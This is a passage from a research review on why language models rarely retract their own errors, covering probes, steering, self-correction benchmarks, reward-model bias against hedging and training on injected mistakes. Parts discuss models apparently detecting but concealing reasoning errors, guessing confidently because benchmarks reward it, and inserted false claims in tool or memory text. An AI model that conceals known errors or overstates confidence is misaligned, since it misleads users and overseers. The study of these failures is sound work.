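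The evidence that DeepSeek's errors were deeper is also thin, because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's shares are 44%, 33% and 22%, but no whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to 44%, so the shares can't cover all of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also reports that hints about an error's location hurt every model, yet in its own results DeepSeek's rate rose from 17% to 27% with a hint. The hints were the models' own guesses, so any harm from them doesn't contradict the benefit that Tyen and colleagues found from true locations. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 82% was measured only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

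The claim has spread anyway, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites it as a finding about weaker and stronger models in general. Results from Stav and colleagues allow a rough check on newer models. The table, calculated from their published outcomes, shows the percentage of each model's wrong answers that became right on the second look. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

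| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro (3 or 2.5) | 100 | 9 | 25 | 16 |

Gemini Pro was the most accurate model on all four tests. It fixed the largest share of its errors on SAT, where it made very few, and the smallest share on the open BBEH questions. The models also faced different errors, so the table can't show that stronger models correct more of their errors, but there is no sign that they generally correct less.

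### What happens at the end of a wrong answer

Yang and Jia's study is the most detailed on retracting without being asked, which is a different task from checking on request. Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and "Name a child of Joe Jackson". For each wrong answer that the model had contradicted in a separate check, they put the question and answer back into its input, stopping right after the name, and let the model continue. A larger model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer, and agreed with a human judge in 77 of 80 cases.

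Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and 15% of those about celebrities' parents. The corresponding rates were 11% and 3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 13% and 1.5% for Olmo 2 7B. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, and 91% of its retractions were justified. The set of errors differed for each model, so the rates are only loosely comparable.

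To find out why the models failed to retract so many errors, Yang and Jia used a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal activity. They trained it on 2,400 right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions that were not chosen for any connection to retraction. If that activity had reflected whether the models' own answers were false, the probe should have separated the wrong answers from the right ones, but it did this badly. It was much better at predicting which answers the model would go on to retract.

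Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's "belief". They conclude that the models mostly let wrong answers stand because they internally treated those answers as true at that moment. Three measures of uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than belief did, scoring between 0.505 and 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the belief

Yang and Jia then altered the model's activity. They took the average difbetween its activity after right answers and after wrong ones, and added or subtracted that difference at the last token of the name. Pushing Llama 8B towards "wrong" raised its retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers from 26% to 93%, and pushing it towards "right" lowered the rate to below 1%.

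The push didn't help Llama tell which answers were wrong. The published rates imply that it also retracted about 87% of its correct answers, up from about 3%. The experiment does show that this signal controls retraction, at least when researchers change it artificially.

The effect depended partly on whether the model stopped writing. Without the push, Llama ended its answer straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. When pushed towards "wrong", it almost never stopped there and often went on to give details such as the person's place of birth. Adding the word "is" after the name, without the push, raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57%. Apparently Llama often produced the fact that exposed its error only when it kept writing, as in "Hillary Clinton is a politician, but she was born in Chicago." Adding "is" didn't help on the questions about parents, and it slightly lowered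 the rates of Qwen and Olmo on the birthplace questions. Writing more doesn't always expose an error. GPT-4 kept writing after it wrongly called 9677 composite, and it produced false factors.

The same push had some effect in mathematics. Yang and Jia took 188 GSM8K problems that Llama had got wrong and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each solution. In one problem, a download had to start again after an interruption, but Llama calculated the time for only the remaining 60% of the file. When pushed towards "wrong" around that figure, Llama wrote that the download had to restart and used the full size. This push led to a correct final answer in 38% of the problems. Pushing the opposite way led to a correct answer in 18%, so nearly half of the benefit may come from disturbing the calculation in any direction.

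Finally, Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models on right answers followed by "is the correct answer" and wrong ones followed by "is not the correct answer". On new birthplace questions, Llama then retracted 85% of its wrong answers, but the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The original probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. They take this to mean that the training improved the model's beliefs and didn't just teach it a phrase.

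That is plausible, but the training also made the next words depend on whether the answer was right. By the end of the name, the model's activity may already have reflected the verdict it was about to write, and the probe may have detected that. A similar doubt applies to the models before fine-tuning. The experiments can't fully separate treating an answer as wrong from being about to retract it.

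### Information that the model doesn't use

Sometimes the network seems to contain information about an error without that information affecting the text. Yang and Jia trained a second probe directly on Llama's right and wrong answers to these questions, and it classified 82% of them correctly. When they used the probe's outputs to decide which way to push, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified. Llama's activity therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones without triggering a retraction. However, the models had produced few correct answers, so the researchers supplied some themselves, and the second probe may partly have learned to recognise names that Llama would not have given.

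In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect and conceal errors in their reasoning. They trained a probe to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. It scored 0.95 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 0.74 for the 7-billion version. When asked how confident it was, the model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and its right ones 4.87.

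But the probe already scored 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, when, according to Yuan and colleagues, no error had yet appeared in the text. A signal that comes before an error can't be the model noticing it. It could reflect how hard the problem is. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They had the models attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to pick one attempt. Its picks were right 62% of the time for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one, compared with 56% and 72% for random picks. At least one attempt was right on about 90% of the problems, so a probe that detected errors should have done far better. In most of the models they compared, wrong attempts did get worse scores than right attempts at the same problem, but that comparison used only 13 to 24 problems per model.

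Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning by removing the error signal as the model wrote. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 percentage points, and they concluded that the signal is a symptom and doesn't influence the reasoning. Yang and Jia got retractions by strengthening a signal that the answer was wrong. The two results are compatible, because removing such a signal would, if anything, make the model less likely to retract its answer.

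*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study of two Qwen3 reasoning models, found less evidence that a model notices its error. To find where a solution failed, the researchers restarted it from many points and had the model finish it several times from each. They defined the failing step as the one after which almost no attempt reached the right answer.

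The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained predicted whether a solution was wrong with a score of 0.81. A classifier that used only text features, such as length and how often the solution backtracked, scored 0.77 or 0.78. No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. In the larger model, however, the probe's estimate of the chance of success dropped at the failing step, compared with other steps at similar positions. Subhnil and colleagues read only two layers of each network, so a different probe might find more. Ye and colleagues, for instance, trained small models on synthetic mathematics and found a clearer signal after mistakes.

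### How much does failure to notice explain?

If noticing an error requires a signal that can change the next sentence, the models Yang and Jia tested usually didn't notice theirs. The signal that controlled retraction mostly marked their wrong answers as true. The information was available elsewhere, though. The models could give the relevant facts in a new conversation, and a probe could often read from Llama's internal activity whether an answer was right.

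For short factual answers, this probably explains most of the missing retractions. When Yang and Jia forced the signal to "wrong", all three small models retracted at least 70% of their wrong answers. If training on edited text had made retraction very improbable even after a model registers an error, most of those answers should have remained unretracted. Forcing the signal may have a stronger effect than anything that occurs naturally, so models could still fail to retract some errors they register in ordinary use.

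This does not explain why the signal marks an answer as true when the model can state facts that contradict it. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as a person's testimony, would have that effect, and training on edited text could strengthen it. Models may therefore fail to notice their errors because of how they learn from human text, which would make this failure part of both explanations rather than an alternative to them.

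It is less clear what happens when a model builds support for an error. Nobody seems to have applied Yang and Jia's probe to claims like "13 × 745 = 9677". If the probe marked the factorisation as false and the model continued anyway, failure to detect the error could not be the reason. Their models had also all been trained as assistants. Pushing a base model towards "wrong" in the same way would test whether web text alone teaches a model to retract an error it has detected.

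## Does training as an assistant discourage retraction?

Nearly all the models in these experiments were chat assistants, so their reluctance to retract may come from training that followed pretraining on web text. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning normally fix their mistakes before submitting the answers, and people who compare answers for preference training may choose the one with no visible mistakes. A model could learn from either stage that good answers don't contain retractions.

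This is close to the edited-text hypothesis, since an example answer is finished text too. The two explanations differ in when a model learns the habit, which matters because developers can rewrite a set of example answers far more easily than trillions of tokens of web text.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures how much a model's correction of an error depends on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. In one condition, the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user asked only the question, and Tsui placed the same wrong answer at the start of the model's reply. Tsui left out the token that marks the end of a reply, so the model could continue and correct itself. Another model judged whether it reached the right answer, which counted even if it didn't admit the mistake.

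The easiest of the three tests has 286 questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", with 3 as the answer. Another uses 1,313 of the GSM8K word problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into one step and a final answer that follows from it. The hardest has 448 mathematics problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had really produced. Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

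blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

On the word problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in the user's message and 1.9% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A model that corrected both kinds of error at the same rate would have a blind spot of zero.

The average was 64.5% across 14 open chat models, all without reasoning training or with their reasoning mode switched off. The table gives the average percentage of errors that these models corrected. The last column covers replies in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong answer.

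| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Correction rates varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B corrected one out of 286. Both learned from huge amounts of web text, so we would expect more similar results if that were the only cause. Differences in post-training could plausibly explain the gap, although the developers' pretraining data differed too.

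The two conditions differ in where the model starts, as well as in who made the error. A model that receives a user's message starts a new reply and can work out the answer from the beginning, while a model that continues after "The answer is 3" is at a point where answers normally end. Yang and Jia found that Llama 8B usually stopped right after naming the wrong politician. Some of the models in Tsui's test may likewise have stopped because the answer looked complete.

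*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for a new reply in every condition. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's earlier thoughts, then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify anything wrong. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in those thoughts. In the others, they also repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

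Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected none of 30 false claims in the baseline condition. It rejected 18 when the claim also came from the user and 26 when it came from memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase. The largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

The attention that repetition draws to a claim explains little of the effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own thoughts, the rejection rate rose by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text mattered more. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rejection rate was 16.7% at baseline, 40% when the repeated claim stood between neutral tags that named no source, and 70% when the tags marked it as memory. Neutral tags therefore produced nearly half of the improvement without attributing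 the claim to anyone else.

The baseline models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim, so they corrected themselves without retracting it. In another test, however, Qwen2.5-72B adopted false claims from its own thoughts 83% of the time and false claims from outside at most 3.3% of the time. The two tests differed in their prompts and choice of problems, and either could affect how often a model silently recovers.

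Chen and colleagues blame instruction tuning, which gives a model a lot of practice in responding to users and tools but little in responding to its own reasoning. All nine of their main models were instruction-tuned, so they could not compare the results with a base model's. They also kept only problems on which a model had already failed to correct a wrong claim unprompted, so their rates don't measure how common such failures are.

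### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot, which is the gap between the two conditions, by 89.3%, but models still corrected only about half of the errors on the harder mathematics. "But" and "However" helped less. On the word problems, they raised the average correction rate from 18% to about 60%, compared with 80% for "Wait".

These models could evidently correct many of the errors but rarely started to. Qwen3-32B, for example, has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off without changing the network. With the mode off, it corrected an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own replies across the three tests. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching on the reasoning mode raised it to 89.4%.

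"Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so a model can score well without being able to tell wrong answers from right ones. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answers, it abandoned many correct ones, and "Wait" might have the same effect. On the word problems, a model still has to find the right number. But 142 of the 286 simple questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model can correct its answer to any of these by switching to the other number.

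### What fine-tuning examples contain

Tsui also counted correction markers in public sets of fine-tuning examples. In five ordinary sets, the median number per answer was zero, and about 5% to 10% of answers contained any. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models also use these markers after an inserted error. QwQ-32B, for instance, began with "Wait" in 72.5% of the word problems.

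The markers include everyday words such as "But" and "No", which often have nothing to do with retraction, as in "But the museum closes on Mondays". So ordinary answers must contain even fewer retractions than markers. The comparison with reasoning models is less certain, because their answers are much longer and would contain more of these words even at the same rate. A reasoning model may also write "Wait" before a check that finds nothing wrong.

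Tsui argues that models write correction markers about as often as the markers appear in their fine-tuning examples. This could explain why ordinary chat models seldom start a correction. But if Gandhi and colleagues are right that backtracking is infrequent even in mathematical web text, a base model may seldom start one either. The counts are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't supply examples of correction, but not that it suppresses a habit the base model had.

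To test the effect of the examples directly, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short pieces of reasoning that included errors and corrections. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. It also corrected fewer of the user's errors, 55.6% instead of 65.2%, so part of the narrowing of the gap came from that decline. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than how to solve the problems.

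DeepSeek had fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 examples of reasoning, over a hundred times as many. Their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary chat versions. The models were not all the same, but the modest difference in results suggests that a few thousand examples can produce much of the reduction. If so, a large set of error-free answers might also be enough to teach a model not to correct itself.

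The fine-tuning result is causal evidence that new data can reduce the blind spot, but Tsui takes it as causal evidence that the make-up of the training data produces it. To find out whether ordinary training examples cause the blind spot, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on polished answers and another on drafts of the same answers with the mistakes and retractions left in. They would also need to compare both copies with the original base model, because a difference between the two copies could mean that the drafts helped, that the polished answers did harm, or both.

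### Whose turn it is

A chat model's input contains special tokens that mark who is speaking. Tsui looked for the effect of these tokens inside two small models and found a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguishes an error in the user's message from the same error in the model's reply.

Tsui then pushed the activity along this direction while the model processed an error in its own reply, making the activity more like that for a user's message. On the word problems, this raised the share of errors that Llama 8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, and a stronger push raised it to 31.4%. Equally strong pushes in a random direction gave 1.9% and 2.8%, and pushing the opposite way brought the share almost to zero. The strongest push sometimes made Llama write the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as if a user had written everything up to that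 point.

So the distinction between speakers influences correction, but it can't account for the whole gap. Even with the strongest push, Llama corrected less than half as many errors in its own output as in a user's message. Adding "Wait" greatly increased correction but had almost no effect on Llama's activity along this direction. Tsui suggests that "Wait" works through associations from pretraining, where people often write it before reconsidering something. If that is right, web text taught these models how to continue a retraction, and post-training left that knowledge in place.

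The distinction between speakers need not come from post-training either. Andreas trained a network on an imaginary encyclopedia, and it learned to represent different kinds of author without any labels. Web pages are also full of usernames and quotation marks, which show when the speaker changes. A base model could therefore already have a signal for a change of speaker, which post-training could then tie to the tokens of the chat format.

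### Mistakes the models really made

The errors in the benchmark appeared in the models' replies, but the models had not made them. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the type of question.

Changing the apparent author was enough for only about one in ten of these errors. This is much lower than the 65.2% that Llama achieved on inserted errors, probably because GPT-4.1 had put those into problems that Llama could often solve. A model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weak, and it has the same weakness when it checks a user's work. Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound on how many errors the models knew enough to catch.

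The blind spot may matter more for snowballed claims such as "13 × 745 = 9677", which the model rejects in a new conversation. But the errors in Tsui's collection were not chosen for being ones the model rejects in a new conversation, so the low percentages are not evidence for or against this.

Models don't always favour their own text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising their own writing and found little or no bias towards it. Revising a text to meet instructions is a different task from retracting a false claim, and a request for revision already invites changes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gap measured with inserted errors will appear whenever a model works on its own writing.

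### Do people prefer answers without retractions?

If preference training discourages retraction, we would expect the people who compare answers to give lower ratings to answers that include a self-correction. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence is about hedging, as in "I think it was 1987".

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined both human raters' choices and a reward model, the network that learns to predict those choices. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that stressed their certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters tended to reject hedged answers and did not favour emphatic ones.

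*One Bias After Another* (2026) later tested several reward models and found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds confident, which may explain the drop.

Hedging can be useful when it is applied to claims that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it didn't hedge and 34% when the experimenters hedged exactly those contributions. When the system chose what to hedge, it also hedged some correct contributions, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in that condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest why a developer might hesitate to reward hedging.

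Unlike a hedge, a retraction such as "It was 1985. Sorry, 1987" ends with a definite answer, and a rater might see it as either careless or honest. Even raters who value retractions could train a model not to make them, because they would prefer an answer that was right from the start.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers. In 80 it makes no error, in 15 it defends an error, and in five it retracts one. Raters always prefer a retracted error to a defended one, but they prefer an answer with no error to both. If developers pair one of the five answers with retractions with another answer at random, it will lose to an error-free answer about 81% of the time and beat a defended error only about 15% of the time. Training lowers the probability of the losing text, including its retraction, so the model could become less likely to retract errors even though raters prefer that to defending them.

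These numbers are made up, and real raters compare answers to the same question. On difficult questions, both answers may contain errors, and raters would prefer the one with a retraction more often. Raters also have to notice an error before they can prefer the answer that retracts it. A useful experiment would show people three versions of an answer (one with no error, one that retracts an error and one that defends it) and check how a reward model scores them.

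### Rewards for a confident guess

Tests that count only right answers create a different incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists ten well-known benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose their training methods by these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

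The argument about admitting ignorance applies only partly to retraction. If the grader looks at the final answer, a model gains a point by changing a wrong answer to a right one, so such tests favour self-correction. But "Sorry, that was wrong, and I don't know the answer" scores the same as defending the error, so these tests would not reward a model for withdrawing a claim unless it had a replacement.

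The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. This rule would also reward retraction if it were applied to the final answer, because withdrawing a wrong answer would raise the score from −9 to 0.

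Post-training seems to make models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration error of the base and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in the chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

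The researchers then put a possible answer in either the user's message or the assistant's and asked the chat models how confident they were that it was right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on the measure of confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers were wrong and the model might never have chosen them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's. A model that becomes more confident in a false claim just because the claim is in its own reply has less reason to retract it.

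This could come from post-training, but also from web text. A person who answers a question online usually knows more about the subject than the person who asked. A model that learned this would trust an answer more when the answer appears in the answerer's turn, even if an experimenter put it there. That would be a form of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

### Do base models have the same blind spot?

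Nobody seems to have measured the blind spot in base models. All 14 models in Tsui's main comparison were chat models. Tsui sometimes calls them "base models", but only to distinguish them from the reasoning models built on them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested true base models and found them better calibrated, but compared answers from the user and the assistant only in the chat versions. Even a model that is well calibrated before it answers may not retract a wrong answer after writing it.

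A base model has no assistant's turn, but researchers could give it a transcript of two people talking, Anna and Ben, in which Anna says that 5 × 16 is 96. They would assign the next line to either Anna or Ben and measure how often the model corrects the mistake. If the base model corrects it much more often as Ben, the gap more likely comes from web text. Post-training is the more likely source if only the chat version of the same model treats the two speakers differently.

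The researchers would need to report the two correction rates as well as the blind spot. A base model that rarely corrected anyone's errors could have a blind spot near zero and still be no better than a chat model at retracting its own. They should also repeat the test after each stage of training, since supervised fine-tuning and preference training could have different effects. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its data and code are public, as long as the first measurement came before its midtraining on worked reasoning.

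## Does adding retractions to the training data teach models to retract?

If models rarely retract because writers deleted their mistakes, putting mistakes and corrections back into the training text should help. Researchers can't recover the deleted mistakes, so they create errors with corrections and compare a model trained on them with one trained on clean solutions. Ye and colleagues found that training on the corrected errors worked well, but Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that it mostly did not.

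### Stepping back before the calculation

Ye and colleagues wanted to control every error, so they used a program to write school-style word problems and their solutions. One problem asks how many backpacks a school has, given facts about its film studios and dance studios. Some quantities depend on others, so the solver must work them out in a suitable order. The arithmetic is easy because every result is reduced to a whole number from 0 to 22, but GPT-4 still failed on problems that needed more than ten operations.

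The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. Retry data contains such false starts, each followed by a special token called BACK. One solution includes "Define Film Studio's School Daypack as BACK. Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W" and then gives W as 13. The number of school daypacks depends on the number of messenger backpacks, so the messenger backpacks had to be worked out first.

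The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the models given retry data were trained on fewer problems. The table shows the percentage of 23-operation problems that the models solved in one version of the test. For the last column, the researchers left the false starts out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, so the false starts were in the models' input but the models were not trained to produce them.

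| Chance of a false start at each step | False starts in the loss | False starts left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | – |
| 5% | 83.9 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Training on mistakes hardly taught the models to make them, though Ye and colleagues had worried that it would. When the chance of a false start in training was 20%, the models used BACK fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Their training text still went straight to a correct sentence 80% of the time, so a correct sentence was usually the most probable one. A correct sentence can be the most probable even when the chance of a false start is 50%. If there are two correct next steps and eight possible false starts, each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each false start about 6%. At 50%, the models did step back two to four times per problem, though less often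 when the false starts were left out of the loss.

The models retracted so rarely that they may have improved by making fewer errors rather than by correcting more of them. Even 0.3 retries per problem could in principle account for the extra 14% of problems solved. But each false start in the training data also shows the model which quantities can't be computed yet, and clean solutions don't contain that information.

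Another of their experiments makes this second explanation more plausible. Ye and colleagues created fake mistakes by copying the start of a later sentence from the correct solution and adding BACK, even when that sentence could have come next. With a 20% chance of a fake mistake, accuracy was 91.0%, nearly as high as with real mistakes. The researchers think the fake mistakes teach a model not to skip steps. With a 50% chance, accuracy dropped to 61.1%, far below that of the model trained on clean solutions.

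### What the regret probe detected

Ye and colleagues also looked for signs that a model trained only on clean solutions could detect its own false starts. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the quantity it had just named could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. The 60% is the better measure of whether a model detects its own errors, because the 99% comes mostly from cases without a mistake.

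This is close to a small-scale version of the edited-text hypothesis. In clean solutions, a calculation always follows "Define Film Studio's School Daypack as". A model trained on these solutions has no examples of writing anything else there, so it will write a calculation even when its internal activity indicates that a number is missing.

The researchers then used a program to delete the model's latest sentence whenever the probe detected a mistake and have the model write another, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to about 80%. Accuracy rose much more with a perfect detector, which no real model has, and with training on retry data. The benefit of retry data therefore can't come just from giving the model another random attempt.

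A rough calculation suggests that a model could gain a lot without noticing every mistake. The model trained on clean solutions failed on about 22% of the problems. If it had noticed 60% of the mistakes that caused those failures, and always recovered, it would have solved about 91% of the problems. The models trained with a 10% or 20% chance of a false start also solved about 91%, though this may be a coincidence.

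### Adding the examples later

Most developers begin with an existing model, so Ye and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from retry data after pretraining. They first tried LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The starting model had solved 78% of the 23-operation problems, and the LoRA-tuned models solved between 63% and 79%. Training all the weights raised this to 88%, but it took as much text as the original pretraining. They concluded that correcting errors requires much larger changes to a network than detecting them does.

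In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested retry data on a practical task, turning questions into database queries. They trained all the weights of OpenCoder, an existing 1.5-billion-parameter code model, on about 9,000 questions with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. They created errors by inserting later steps too early, much like the fake mistakes that Ye and colleagues used. The model scored 54.7% after training on clean reasoning and 58.7% when each step had a 20% chance of an inserted error. Results on the hardest questions were erratic. The model scored 39.5% on them after training on clean reasoning, 43.3% with a 30% chance of an error, and 34.6% with a 40% chance.

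This is good evidence that retry data can help outside synthetic mathematics, but weaker evidence that the model learned to correct itself. Raczkowska and colleagues point out that the model was less confident in the words before BACK than in those after it. But they chose the inserted errors at random, and random text is hard to predict, so any model that had learned the pattern would be less confident in those errors, whether or not it could detect mistakes.

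They also report that LoRA was ineffective, because none of their LoRA models did better than the model trained on clean reasoning. But that model had all its weights trained, and LoRA may have been worse than full training for learning to write queries. A fair comparison would need a LoRA model trained on clean reasoning.

### Admitting a mistake and then repeating it

Some developers of self-driving cars shift the camera's position at random during training and teach the program to steer back to the middle of the lane. Wu and colleagues adapted this method for three small chat models (from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families) and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

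The researchers changed a fifth of the training solutions by adding one to four wrong steps to each. In one example, the sum of 9872 and 86380 is given as 106252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum, 96252. They left the wrong steps out of the loss. They also trained a second copy of each model on clean solutions only.

Training on planted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

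Wu and colleagues tested whether the models recognised errors by cutting solutions off just after the first wrong step and letting the models continue. Some solutions contained planted errors. The others contained errors made by the copy trained on clean solutions, which was very similar to the tested model but not identical.

In Sudoku, Qwen admitted 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the errors its copy had made. In multiplication, Gemma admitted 83% of the planted errors and 20% of its copy's. Qwen did better in multiplication, admitting all the planted errors and 78% of its copy's, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of its copy's. In a quarter of the cases that it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong step again, so a model could write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeat the mistake.

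One possible explanation is that the planted errors were unlike those that models make. Wu and colleagues checked this for multiplication. They collected 100 wrong solutions from each model, and for each solution their program generated 10,000 errors at the step that had gone wrong. The generated errors included the model's exact error in 95% to 99% of cases.

But these figures don't cover Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell furthest. One match in 10,000 is also a lenient standard. By a stricter one, the program gave the model's exact error a probability above 15% in about 70% of Qwen's wrong solutions and 30% of Gemma's. Qwen was also much better than Gemma at recognising its copy's errors in multiplication. This hints that a closer match helps, but the comparison includes only two models.

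Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors in where they occur, which the coverage test doesn't capture. The program plants errors at random, so many of them are in sums that the model would have got right. If the model can work out 96252, it can compare that with the 106252 in the text. But if its own calculation produced 106252, calculating again will probably give the same result. This would explain why a model can admit an error and then repeat it. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the check to change its calculation.

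### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that Ye and colleagues pretrained models from scratch while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing ones, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues got most of the benefit when they retrained all the weights of a finished model, and Raczkowska and colleagues got some of it with only about 9,000 questions. Wu and colleagues don't mention using LoRA, and their training did teach Qwen to admit every planted error in multiplication, though this didn't fully transfer to other errors.

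The position of the error probably matters more. In the retry data, BACK comes before any calculation, so the text doesn't yet contain a false statement. To use it correctly, a model only has to detect that a number it needs is missing from the text above. Wu and colleagues put the admission after a finished sum, so the model has to check the sum, which is about as hard as doing it.

They included Sudoku because a move is easier to check than to find. But only half of the errors they planted were invalid moves, such as putting the same digit in a row twice. The other half filled in a cell that could still take more than one digit, which is a harder error to spot.

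The multiplication task is a better guide to snowballing than the retry data, because an error such as "13 × 745 = 9677" is a complete false statement.

The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues report large gains on problems longer than those in training, but on 15-operation problems, which were within the training range, accuracy rose only from 99.1% to 99.9%. Wu and colleagues tested models on the same kinds of problems they had trained on, and a ten-point gain in Sudoku still matters. It would help to run Wu and colleagues' test on the models that Ye and colleagues trained. Researchers would cut each solution off after a false start that the model had made itself, then count how often it wrote BACK.

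Both studies used artificial tasks in which a program could identify every error and supply the correct step. Neither tested factual claims, where there may be nothing in the text to check the claim against.

Together, the two studies suggest a limit to the edited-text hypothesis. Suppose writers had always published their drafts with every mistake and correction left in. A model trained on those drafts would learn that writers often retract what they have said, and it might learn to retract the errors it could recognise. But the mistakes in the drafts would be more like planted errors than the model's own, because other people made them for different reasons. The model could therefore still miss many of the errors that come from its own faulty calculations or false beliefs. Removing mistakes from published text may help explain why models don't retract errors they have detected, but not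 why they fail to detect so many.

### Whose mistakes does the model learn from?

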